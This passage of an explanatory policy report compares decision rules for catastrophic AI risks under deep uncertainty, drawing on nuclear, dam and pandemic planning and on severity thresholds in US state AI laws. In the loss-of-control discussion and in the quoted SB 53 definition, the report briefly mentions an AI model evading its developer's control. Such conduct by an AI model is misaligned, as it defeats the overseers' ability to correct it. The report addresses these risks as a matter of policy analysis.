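Minimax regret is a better choice when excessive caution and insufficient caution could both cause large losses. It requires an agreed list of options and reasonably accurate estimates of both the harm and the benefits. The analyst should report the values at which the choice changes. In the release example, minimax regret favors restricted release if the catastrophic loss under restrictions is below $100 billion, or below $80 billion if open release is not an option. If the plausible losses run from $20 billion to $400 billion, minimax regret doesn't settle which option to choose.

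The Laplace rule is reasonable only if there is a natural way to divide up the states, as with the faces of a die. AI misuse has no such division, so an analyst who uses the rule should try several and see whether the choice changes. The Hurwicz rule is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling the disagreement. If one official favours restricted release and another favours withholding, the weight on the worst case at which the choice changes shows how pessimistic someone would have to be to agree with each official.

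All four rules need a finished table. Helgeson points out that someone must already have thought of every option worth considering and every contingency that matters, and divided up the possibilities in a useful way. For AI misuse, building the table may be the hardest part. When people can't agree on one, looking for options that perform adequately across many futures may be more useful.

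## Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method of testing options across many possible futures to find where each one fails. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it around 2000 for *deep uncertainty*, in which analysts do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of its outcomes. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

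The method grew out of a dispute at RAND about combat simulations. In April 1982, when a British fleet set out for the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, because they thought their simulations were useful for insight, not prediction. In robust decision making, analysts look for a plan's weaknesses using a model that nobody trusts as a forecast.

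In ordinary decision analysis, people agree on the probabilities and then rank the options. Here they start with the options and leave likelihood until last, when they know which likelihoods would change the choice. The steps are:

1. List the options, the uncertainties, the goals and a model that connects them.
2. Run the model for each option in many futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain inputs.
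3. Find the conditions under which an option misses its goals, a step known as *scenario discovery*.
4. Revise the option and test it again.
5. Show decision makers the trade-offs between the options that remain.

### A grid of 27 futures

All the numbers in this example are invented. A safeguard costs $0.2 billion a year. The event it guards against happens 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01 times a year and causes a loss of $30 billion, $300 billion or $3,000 billion. The safeguard removes 20%, 50% or 80% of the harm. Three values for each of three inputs make 27 futures. The goal is for the safeguard to prevent more harm than it costs, and the model is one line:

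net benefit per year = frequency × loss × effectiveness − $0.2 billion

Several pairs of frequency and loss have the same product, so the results fit in five rows. The last three columns give the net benefit in billions of dollars a year.

| Frequency × loss, per year | Number of pairs | 20% effective | 50% effective | 80% effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.003 billion | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
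| $0.03 billion | 2 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| $0.3 billion | 3 | −0.14 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| $3 billion | 2 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| $30 billion | 1 | +5.8 | +14.8 | +23.8 |

The safeguard pays for itself in 12 of the 27 futures. It always does so when the expected annual loss (frequency times loss) is at least $3 billion. When the expected annual loss is $0.3 billion, it does so only if it is 80% effective.

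The figure of 12 out of 27 depends on which values the analyst chose to test, so it is not a probability. She could change it without learning anything more about the danger. If she added a frequency of 0.00001, the safeguard would be worthwhile in 12 of 36 futures, or 33%. If she added 0.1 instead, it would be worthwhile in 21 of 36, or 58%.

The useful finding is the boundary between success and failure, which is the same in both cases. The safeguard saves more than it costs if the event's annual frequency times its loss exceeds $1 billion at 20% effectiveness, $0.4 billion at 50% and $0.25 billion at 80%. A $300 billion event would therefore have to happen more often than once in 300, 750 or 1,200 years, respectively. An official who can't estimate the frequency may still be able to say whether it is above or below those thresholds.

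This repeats the break-even calculation for several losses and levels of effectiveness. With three inputs and a one-line formula, analysts can find the boundary with algebra. They need a computer when the model is a simulation with dozens of inputs and no formula for the boundary.

### Scenario discovery

In a large simulation, the failures may be scattered across many combinations of inputs, so analysts use a data-mining algorithm to look for a few simple regions that contain most of them. A good region contains a large share of all the failures (high *coverage*), consists mostly of failures (high *density*), and is simple enough for people to understand. These aims usually conflict. In the grid, the region where frequency times loss is at most $0.3 billion covers all 15 failures, but 3 of its 18 futures are successes. Lowering the limit to $0.03 billion removes those 3 successes but also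 6 of the failures.

Helgeson describes a study by Groves and Lempert of the water supply on California's south coast. Their model of urban water demand had 16 uncertain inputs, and they compared 24 combinations of new supply projects and efficiency improvements. They focused on the combination that looked best under the state's own demand projections. They ran the model from 2000 to 2030 in 500 possible futures, and counted that combination as failing in any future where another would have cost less by more than a set amount.

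The algorithm found two regions that together contained 75% of the failures. In "Soft Landing", the plan built more supply than people needed, and in "Rapid Growth" it built too little. Only three of the 16 inputs defined these regions: population growth, the amount of water people would save without any programme, and the cost of efficiency measures. A water agency could therefore focus on monitoring those three.

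Because the regions are simple, they match the failures only roughly. More than a third of the futures in each region were not failures, and a quarter of the failures were in neither region. The sample was also small for 16 inputs, since testing every combination of a high and a low value for each would take 65,536 runs. The regions also describe the weaknesses of one plan, so they may be a poor guide to those of the other plans. Helgeson notes that analysts can reduce this bias by repeating the exercise around a different plan.

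### Revising the option

Knowing where an option fails helps people design a better one. The safeguard in the grid fails mostly because it is too expensive for small risks, so suppose a cheaper version costs $0.05 billion a year and is half as effective. The cheaper version pays for itself in 15 futures, compared with 12 for the original. Regret is again the shortfall from the best available option, and an option's total cost is the price of the safeguard plus the remaining expected harm.

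| | No safeguard | Cheaper version | Full safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures in which it is the best option | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Largest regret, per year | $23.8 billion | $11.9 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Futures with a total cost of at most $2 billion a year | 18 | 20 | 22 |

Having no safeguard is the best option in the most futures, but it can also be the most expensive mistake. The full safeguard can waste at most $0.2 billion a year. Analysts who use robust decision making generally present a table like this rather than a single best option, because the choice depends on what the decision maker wants to avoid.

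The largest regret comes from the worst future in the grid, so it depends on the analyst's judgement that a $3,000 billion loss once a century is plausible. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a forum post that recommends these methods, drew the objection that such choices are arbitrary. Its writer accepted this and agreed that planning around wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive. Analysts therefore have to justify the range of futures as they would justify a "credible" scenario.

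A revised option can also be a plan that changes as people learn more. Planners choose signposts to monitor and decide in advance what they will do if one appears. In Helgeson's example, managers of Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport might monitor emissions from the aircraft that use it and raise landing fees for the dirtiest planes if emissions grew by more than 10%. Similarly, an AI developer could begin with the cheaper safeguard and switch to the full one if tests showed that its model could guide a novice through a difficult stage of making a pathogen. Such a plan works only if the signpost appears early enough for people to act.

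### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad describe Robalino and Lempert's early application of robust decision making to climate policy. Economists generally favour a carbon tax for cutting emissions, but disagree about whether governments should also subsidise clean technology. The answer depends partly on how quickly a new technology gets cheaper as more people use it and how much users learn from one another, and nobody could predict either well.

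Robalino and Lempert built a simulation with thirty uncertain inputs, in which many producers each choose among high-, medium- and low-emission technologies. They kept only input combinations that reproduced the previous fifty years of economic growth and energy use, and used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 futures that differed from each other as much as possible. Although all of these futures fitted the same history, their mid-twenty-first-century emissions varied by up to a factor of ten.

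In each future, the researchers calculated the regret, in lost world economic output, of four policies: doing nothing, a tax, a subsidy, and both together. Doing nothing and the subsidy alone consistently did worse than the other two. The combination generally did better than the tax alone, except where climate damage was small or clean technology would spread easily without help. The combination's regret was small even in those futures, while the tax alone had large regret in the futures that favoured the combination.

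Robalino and Lempert drew a chart with the probability of high climate damage on one axis and the probability that clean technology would have difficulty spreading on the other. A line separated the beliefs under which the tax was the better policy from those under which the combination was better. Readers could find their own beliefs on the chart and see which policy to prefer. People who disagreed about both probabilities might still be on the same side of the line.

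This comparison varied only a few of the thirty inputs, so the researchers finally ran an automated search through the others for a future that would overturn the conclusion, and found none. That is a stronger test than most policy models get, but it covered only futures the model could produce. For example, the researchers had assumed that no technology would spread faster than the fastest on record. The study also does not show that the method leads to better decisions in practice. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust decision making is too young to have a track record, since the policies it informs take decades to play out.

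### Applications to AI policy

Work on using the method for AI policy seems to be mostly at the proposal stage. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, calls for a shared model that would generate tens of thousands of futures in which think tanks could test their plans. These would include shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that halts chip exports. The writer was not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance, and also warns that if the model succeeded, organisations relying on it might all make the same mistake.

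Other work supports the general approach but does not apply it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts of human-level AI to structure scenarios rather than optimising plans around a single forecast. It adds that plans for difficult scenarios often work well in easier ones. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators facing deep uncertainty need the capacity to act early and respond quickly as conditions change, which is close to the idea of an adaptive plan.

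*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) runs a large simulation of AI policies, but for a different purpose. It studies harms from generative AI in the media, such as political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested 31 measures against these harms, which gives about two billion possible combinations. A language model rewrites three short stories about the harm as if a given combination were in force, and another model, aligned with ratings from the public, scores how much less severe and widespread the harm has become. An algorithm then searches for the combinations with the best total score across harm reduction, cost and public support.

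The best combination changes substantially with the weights on those three goals, so the simulation tests how much the choice depends on people's values. Because every combination faces the same three stories, the simulation does not test how much the choice depends on the facts. Barnett and colleagues also stress that the scores measure perceived harm. A study of robustness would vary the facts and look for the conditions under which a promising combination fails.

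The main obstacle to applying robust decision making to catastrophic misuse is probably the lack of a good model. Engineers can calculate how much water a reservoir will hold from rainfall and temperature, but nobody has a comparably well-tested way to calculate how many attacks a safeguard on an AI system would prevent. Analysts could still start with existing models. Righetti's estimate of deaths from AI-enabled epidemics, for example, multiplies six parameters. Instead of giving each parameter a probability distribution, an analyst could test a safeguard against many combinations of plausible values and report the combinations for which it is no longer worthwhile.

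### Robust satisficing

People who know the trade-offs still need a rule for choosing between options. Researchers in this field tend to recommend *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the option that performs well enough across the widest range of futures. "Well enough" can mean meeting a fixed standard or keeping regret small. Minimax regret is a stricter measure of robustness because it depends only on the largest regret.

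In the example, the full safeguard is the most robust option if "well enough" means a total cost of at most $2 billion a year. If the limit is $0.25 billion, the cheaper version is the most robust, because it meets the limit in 12 futures and each of the other options does so in 9. The choice of limit can therefore determine which option is most robust. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the literature on how low regret must be to count as small, and presume that decision makers must set the limit themselves.

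They also raise two deeper challenges. The first is that robust satisficing may depend on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. To say that one option succeeds in more futures than another, an analyst must measure how much of the range each set of futures makes up. Counting every future equally is equivalent to giving them equal probabilities, as the Laplace rule does, and assigning a value of 1 to acceptable outcomes and 0 to all others.

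Analysts can compare options across a set of probability distributions and prefer the option whose expected result is acceptable under most of them. But if they assign a probability to each distribution, they can average the distributions into a single probability for the event. For example, someone who gives even odds to annual chances of 0.1% and 1% is in effect using an annual chance of 0.55%.

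Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply on behalf of robust satisficing. Some philosophers hold that vague evidence calls for an equally vague state of belief, which the whole set of distributions represents. On this view, the set is not a list of candidates of which exactly one is correct, so a measure of how much of it favours an option is not a probability. However, writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that they think one candidate is correct. The reply also fails when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to avoid there.

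An analyst can avoid this problem by reporting the boundary without the count. The decision maker then has to judge which side of the boundary the world is on. That is still a judgement about likelihood, but she makes it openly and needs only a rough answer.

The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for "good enough" when a better option is available. The economist Herbert Simon defended satisficing as a way to save effort, because someone who examines options one at a time can stop at the first acceptable one. That defence doesn't apply to comparing options that have already been identified. Taken literally, robust satisficing could even permit choosing a climate policy that is acceptable in most futures over one that cuts emissions further in every future.

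Mogensen and Thorstad reply that people can treat robust satisficing as a minimum requirement, and then discard any option that is worse than another in every future. They also argue for robust satisficing by analogy with voting, treating each probability distribution as a voter. Choosing the option that is best under the most distributions resembles an election in which each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles *approval voting*, in which voters name every candidate they find acceptable.

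Ranking options by the number of futures in which each is best can split the count between similar options, just as similar candidates can split a vote. In the safeguard example, the cheaper version is better than no safeguard in 15 of the 27 futures. If the full safeguard is added as an option, the two safeguards split those 15 futures, 6 and 9, and having no safeguard comes first with 12. This can't happen under the $2 billion standard, because whether an option meets the standard does not depend on the other options.

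The argument works only if the standard for "good enough" doesn't depend on which options are being compared. Researchers who use robust decision making usually judge options by regret, which depends on the other options, so Mogensen and Thorstad think they should change their practice. A fixed standard also suits catastrophes better. If climate change were about to make the planet uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that approval voting may not be the best voting method, and that other methods don't need a standard of "good enough". They regard this as the strongest remaining obstacle to justifying the norm.

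### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's *info-gap decision theory* also favours options that perform well enough despite severe uncertainty. The analyst starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then, for each option, widens the range of possible error around the estimate until the option could fall short. The analyst prefers the option that tolerates the largest error.

Its weakness is that it explores only values near the first guess. Suppose an analyst's best estimate is that frequency times loss is $0.3 billion a year and that the full safeguard is 80% effective. If effectiveness stays fixed, the safeguard is no longer worth its cost when the true value is more than about 17% below the estimate, so it looks fragile. If her first guess had been $30 billion, the safeguard would still be worth its cost even if the true value were 99% lower. Under deep uncertainty, she may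 have little reason to prefer one guess to the other.

The search also ends at the nearest failure. So an option that narrowly misses the standard near the first guess but does well everywhere else would rank below one that is acceptable near the guess and disastrous further away. In robust decision making, the analyst doesn't need a starting best estimate and tests distant futures as well as near ones. She can still miss a failure if she sets the range of futures too narrowly.

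## What worst-case planning can justify

Officials can make some decisions from a severity estimate because the choice would be the same at almost any likelihood an analyst could defend. Other decisions depend on the likelihood. Officials can quickly tell which kind they face by asking whether their choice would change if the event were ten times more or less probable.

### Decisions that need little information about likelihood

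The number of hospital beds a city would need after a nerve-agent attack depends on the number of casualties, not on how often such attacks happen. Whether the beds are worth paying for depends on both their cost and how often the city would need them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bed would prevent $5 million of harm each time it was needed. A folding bed in a warehouse costs $1,000 a year, so it is worth keeping if the city would need it more than once in 5,000 years. A bed with permanent staff costs $500,000 a year, so it is worth keeping only if the city would need it more than once in ten years. An estimate of severity is therefore almost enough to decide the size of a cheap reserve, but deciding the size of an expensive one also requires an estimate of likelihood.

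Writing a response plan mostly takes staff time. The plan's instructions, such as who disconnects a substation and who warns the hospitals, apply only once the event has happened, so the planners can take the event as given. The plan may still be worthless. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke describes "fantasy documents", such as plans for huge oil spills that set out a clean-up nobody could carry out. Knowing how likely a spill is would not make such a plan workable.

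Liability cover is the money a firm must have available to pay the people it harms. A severity estimate indicates how large the claims could be. Insurers also need to estimate the likelihood of a claim to price the cover, but legislators can leave that estimate to them if someone is willing to sell the cover.

Worst-case planning can justify research before anyone knows the likelihood of a catastrophe, because research is often how people learn it. If the modelled death toll is in the millions, a government can reasonably pay for laboratory trials that measure how much AI helps novices. This reasoning does not extend to research that could itself cause the harm, such as some work on pathogens.

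### Decisions that need more

Severity alone is a poor basis for ranking different kinds of risk. *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a large meteor hitting a house, which would be devastating but is so improbable that the risk is low. In a hypothetical case, an outbreak that kills 10 million people once in 20,000 years kills an average of 500 a year. Heatwaves that kill 2,000 people every year are a larger risk, although the outbreak is 5,000 times as severe. Severity can be used to rank two risks that are about equally likely, such as those from two strains of a virus in the same laboratory.

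Budgets are even harder to justify by worst-case planning, because how much to spend depends on how likely the loss is. Completely preventing a $1 trillion loss is worth up to $1 trillion if the loss is certain to happen next year, but only up to $1 million if its chance is one in a million. Money spent on one hazard is also unavailable for others, and a department that set budgets by severity would give the most to whichever team described the worst disaster.

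Banning a beneficial activity requires the most information about likelihood, because people lose the benefits even if the disaster would never have happened. In the earlier example, losing $50 billion a year of useful research raised the break-even likelihood from 0.04% to about 10% a year. Anyone who uses severity alone to defend a ban has to argue that the benefits matter little, which is one of Gardiner's conditions for maximin.

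### Reactor accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

In 1957, while the US Congress was considering a law to insure the new nuclear power industry, one of its committees asked how bad a reactor accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory studied the question for the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The resulting report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, estimated the effects of the worst possible accidents at a typical reactor.

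*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes an accident in which a reactor loses its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building fail. Such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also lists 43,000 injuries. Experts polled by the Atomic Energy Commission put the likelihood at around one in a million per reactor per year, but the commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact probability.

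Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 1998 report to Congress by Bailey, Blake and colleagues, says the law was meant to stop the threat of enormous claims from keeping companies out of nuclear power and to make sure there was money for victims. Operators of commercial reactors had to buy as much insurance as insurers would sell, which was $60 million in 1957. The government added $500 million, and the Act capped total liability at $560 million, the sum of the two.

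The severity estimate in WASH-740 showed that private insurance would fall far short, but Congress did not set the cover to match it. The cover was 8% of the estimated property damage. The present formula doesn't use a harm estimate either. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the cap at about $16.3 billion per accident, made up of as much as $165.9 million from each of 95 reactors and $500 million of ordinary insurance held by the plant that had the accident. The total changes with the number of reactors, the available insurance and inflation.

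Justifying a cap on liability takes more information about likelihood than justifying mandatory insurance, because victims may go unpaid for losses above the cap. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Envtl. Study Group* (1978) summarises the Supreme Court's decision that a $560 million cap on liability for nuclear accidents was constitutional. The justices relied partly on the view that an accident costing more than that was extremely improbable, and partly on a commitment by Congress to take further action if one happened.

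Meanwhile, WASH-740 was influencing the much broader debate over whether to have nuclear power at all. Time magazine judged that the report's example of a catastrophic accident had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. A 1965 update made matters worse for the AEC by raising the estimate to as many as 45,000 deaths, because reactors had become larger.

The AEC tried to put the update in context by estimating the probability of a major accident. One contractor, using very limited operating data, could show only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two a year. Another method gave a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

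### What probabilistic assessment changed

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) assigned probabilities to individual failures, and officials expected it to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. According to Wellock, the 1974 draft put the chance at one in 17,000, about sixty times higher, but found that the consequences would usually be much milder than WASH-740 had suggested.

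Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several safety systems at once. Someone who studied only the worst accident would have had little reason to examine these causes. Regulators could see from the probabilities which weaknesses to fix first, even though the overall estimate was unreliable.

The study's critics had good reason to complain. *The Reactor Safety Study*, an official NRC history of the project, recounts that outside reviewers called some of the study's calculations "indefensible" and criticised the "soothing tones" of its executive summary. The NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, disavowed the summary in 1979. Two months later, the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which the study had identified as important.

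Jamali (2010), in *Use of risk measures in design and licensing of future reactors*, points out that engineers built existing nuclear plants with backup systems and safety margins before anyone had calculated the plants' risk. Later probabilistic studies generally confirmed that these design rules were conservative. The margins also gave some protection against failures that nobody had foreseen, which no probability model would include. Jamali worries that designers of new reactors may give up such margins to meet a numerical target.

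The history of nuclear power fits fairly well with the distinction between decisions that need only a severity estimate and those that also need probabilities. A severity estimate was enough to show that accident victims needed more cover than insurers would sell, but regulators needed probabilities, even poor ones, to decide which failures deserved the most attention.

### Dam safety

American dam regulators classify dams by the harm their failure would cause. A dam has high hazard potential if its failure would probably kill someone, and significant hazard potential if its failure would probably kill nobody but could cause serious economic or environmental damage. The classification doesn't depend on the dam's condition, so a sound new dam above a town is in the same class as a cracked old one.

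Worst-case planning is reasonable for deciding which dam owners must write an emergency plan, because the plan is cheap and people downstream would need it however the dam failed. It is less helpful for deciding which dam to repair first. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many large dams in the western states, also estimates how likely its dams are to fail when it prioritizes repairs.

Regulators also use the class to decide how large a flood a dam must withstand. For many high-hazard dams, the standard is the *probable maximum flood*. Engineers calculate it from the *probable maximum precipitation*, traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain meteorologically possible at a place over a given time. Despite the name, the traditional method does not estimate how likely that much rain is.

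In *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a committee of the US National Academies recommended replacing this definition with a depth of rain that has an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded, for a specified period of climate. The committee also wanted the estimates to account for climate change and include their uncertainty. It recommended improving the present method, which relies on scaling up past storms, in the short term and using detailed climate models to simulate extreme rainfall in the longer term.

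The committee's proposal would state a likelihood that the old standard left out. That likelihood matters because a larger spillway is expensive, and its value depends on how often the dam would need it. AI regulators could copy the hazard classes more easily than the new rainfall standard, because they have no equivalent of rain gauges and weather models for estimating how often people will attempt an attack.

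### Britain's influenza plan

Before 2020, British officials planned mainly for an influenza pandemic. The government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2017) described a reasonable worst case in which up to half the population had symptoms and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. For new infectious diseases other than influenza, it gave a figure of up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom.

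The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied too much on a single scenario and its likelihood. They had planned to deal with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread, and had given too little thought to vulnerable people and to how one emergency can cause another. The Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range of scenarios, and consider how to prevent an emergency as well as respond to it.

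The death toll in the influenza scenario was high enough, since its upper end was well above the toll from COVID-19. But the scenario assumed widespread infection, so officials had little reason to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. Some of the preparation still helped against COVID-19. Officials used a draft influenza law as a basis for emergency legislation in 2020, and hospitals used protective equipment stockpiled for influenza. Influenza antivirals, however, did not work against a coronavirus.

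The British case qualifies the claim that response plans need little information about likelihood. Planners don't need an exact probability, but those who prepare for only one scenario are in effect betting that it will be the one that happens. The British planners had likelihood estimates, which encouraged them to concentrate on influenza. Considering a second plausible scenario, with a disease that people could contain, would have helped them more than a better probability estimate for influenza.

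### Ruin and the burden of proof in AI

For AI, the disagreement is sharpest over harms that might be both enormous and permanent. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool when an action could lead to *ruin*, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. Their reason is that people cannot recover from ruin and benefit from later gains, as they can after an ordinary loss.

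Repeating a risky action raises the chance that it eventually causes ruin. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin each time, and the chances are independent, repeating it 1,000 times gives about a 63% chance of ruin. Taleb and his co-authors would therefore require anyone proposing such an action to show that it is safe. They argue that genetically modified crops call for this precaution because they could spread uncontrollably, but that nuclear accidents are local enough for ordinary risk management.

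The ruin argument replaces an estimate of likelihood with a judgement about the type of harm. A contagious engineered pathogen could plausibly count as ruin, but a regional blackout would not, because it stops at the edge of the grid and people can repair the damage. People disagree about whether ruin is a realistic outcome for advanced AI in general. Precaution can also create its own dangers, as Sunstein warns, so the precautionary principle may not recommend anything definite. Phillips-Robins rejects the principle for extreme risks partly because he finds it indeterminate in practice.

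Some AI researchers who favour strong precautions want more probability estimates. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the safety frameworks that five AI companies had published by early 2025. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but the views in it are the authors' own. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present knowledge, and they want companies that disagree to show their reasoning.

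They want each company to estimate the total risk it is creating, including from dangers it hasn't identified, and to say how much risk it would accept. They also want it to estimate how often its tests will miss a dangerous capability and how often its safeguards will fail, and to stop if the estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits. None of the five frameworks included a process for producing such estimates.

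Collman and colleagues anticipate the objection that critics would dispute any number a company published. They reply that the purpose of publishing a number is largely to give critics something specific to challenge.

The nuclear record offers some support for that reply, since fierce criticism of the Reactor Safety Study exposed its bad calculations, and its useful findings survived. But the record also shows that a company's own estimate can be far lower than other experts' estimates. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, regulators and manufacturers disagreed about how often a reactor would fail to shut down when it should. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. According to Wellock, experts in three countries put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and an AEC adviser dismissed the company's figures as "fake probabilities". A requirement to publish numbers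 therefore needs outside reviewers who can reject them.

### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can produce numbers good enough for this purpose. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of estimating a probability. Forecasters can count similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Forecasters can also work from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, but a good record of forecasting elections or wars is weak evidence of skill at forecasting events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such estimates.

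*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example through stronger cyber defences and better reporting of AI incidents. It opposes nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, partly because a society that depends on a few systems would be badly hurt if one of them failed. Many of the measures it favours would be useful even if AI turned out to be much less dangerous than some people fear.

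Resilience suits the pandemic and blackout cases well because both leave survivors who can rebuild, and preparation reduces the damage. It helps much less against a loss of control that kills everyone or prevents recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a sudden catastrophe is unlikely, but this is itself a judgement about likelihood. If the probabilities are too unreliable to justify a restriction, they also cannot show that going without one is safe.

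When nobody can establish how likely a catastrophe is, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof, because a developer can't show that the risk is low and a regulator can't show that it is high. It is better to assign the burden according to how much harm a mistake would do. If a restriction would delay a minor product by a month, it is reasonable to ask the developer for proof that the risk is low, but a regulator who wants to halt a whole field of research for decades should need better evidence than a severity estimate.

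### The possible and the probable

In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), the sociologist Frank Furedi criticises worst-case thinking more broadly. He argues that policymakers increasingly ask what could possibly go wrong instead of what probably will, and then act as if the possible were probable. He thinks this encourages fear and leads people to treat uncertainty as a threat.

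In *Worst Cases* (2006), Clarke defends what he calls *possibilistic thinking*. He argues that people and organisations often use low probabilities as an excuse to ignore disasters. Asking "what if?" makes them consider who would be harmed and whether anyone could help. For example, the owners of a nuclear plant might say that a meltdown is very improbable, but nearby residents still wouldn't know whether they could escape one. Clarke wants people to use possibilistic thinking alongside probabilistic thinking.

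The two positions conflict less when applied to a specific decision. The mere possibility of a meltdown is enough to justify residents' asking for a workable evacuation route. Closing the plant needs much more justification, because it has costs even if the plant would never have had an accident. WASH-740, a calculation commissioned for an insurance law, became a leading argument against nuclear power, which illustrates Furedi's concern. The Reactor Safety Study illustrates Clarke's, because some in the industry had asked why anyone should study the consequences if the probability was so low.

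### What makes a measure easier to justify

Cheap measures, such as the folding beds, are easier to justify on severity alone because they are worth their cost even if the catastrophe is very unlikely.

A precaution is easier to justify if it can be reversed, because being wrong then does less harm. If a regulator delays an AI model for six months and the danger turns out to be small, people lose six months of benefits. In the meantime, researchers may learn enough to estimate the likelihood. A temporary measure can easily become permanent, though, so the regulator should set an expiry date and say what evidence would justify an extension. The case for delay is stronger when release would be irreversible, since a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

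Finally, a measure is easier to justify if it would be useful in many scenarios. Suppose better ventilation in public buildings costs $300 million a year and would reduce the harm from a $1 trillion engineered pandemic by 10%. With no other benefits, it would be worthwhile only if the pandemic's annual probability were above 0.3%. But if cleaner air also prevented $250 million a year of harm from ordinary respiratory illness, pandemic protection would need to be worth only the remaining $50 million, and a probability above 0.05% would be enough. If it prevented more than $300 million a year of harm from ordinary illness, the ventilation would be worth buying even if nobody ever released an engineered pathogen.

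## Severity thresholds in AI laws and company frameworks

Lawmakers and AI companies use severity figures to decide which risks a law or a company's safety framework covers, and to trigger safeguards, such as restricting who may use a model. A *consequence-based threshold* is a rule triggered by the size or kind of harm that could result, with no stated probability, while a *capability threshold* is triggered by what an AI model can do. Most frameworks use severity to choose which risks to cover and capability to decide when safeguards start.

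### The $1 billion line in three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier" models, which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

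- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The New York and Illinois definitions use almost the same words. New York's amendment to its RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) became law on 27 March 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly), on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

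The definition fits an engineered pandemic better than a blackout. Expert help from a model is enough for a biological weapon, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If hackers directed an attack on a power grid and used an AI model as an assistant, the attack would apparently fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. Also, most of the loss from a blackout is lost business, not damaged property. The three states count intangible property, but a court might have to decide whether a shop's lost sales qualify.

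The single-incident requirement also excludes some large losses. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes an earlier draft of SB 53 that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Under the final wording, a campaign that did $200 million of damage to each of ten utilities might not count, even though the total would be $2 billion. But the final law covers smaller casualty events than an earlier version, which set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

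An incident qualifies if it meets either the casualty threshold or the damage threshold. One that seriously injured 51 people would qualify even if nobody died, but one that killed 50 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not, because it falls short of both thresholds.

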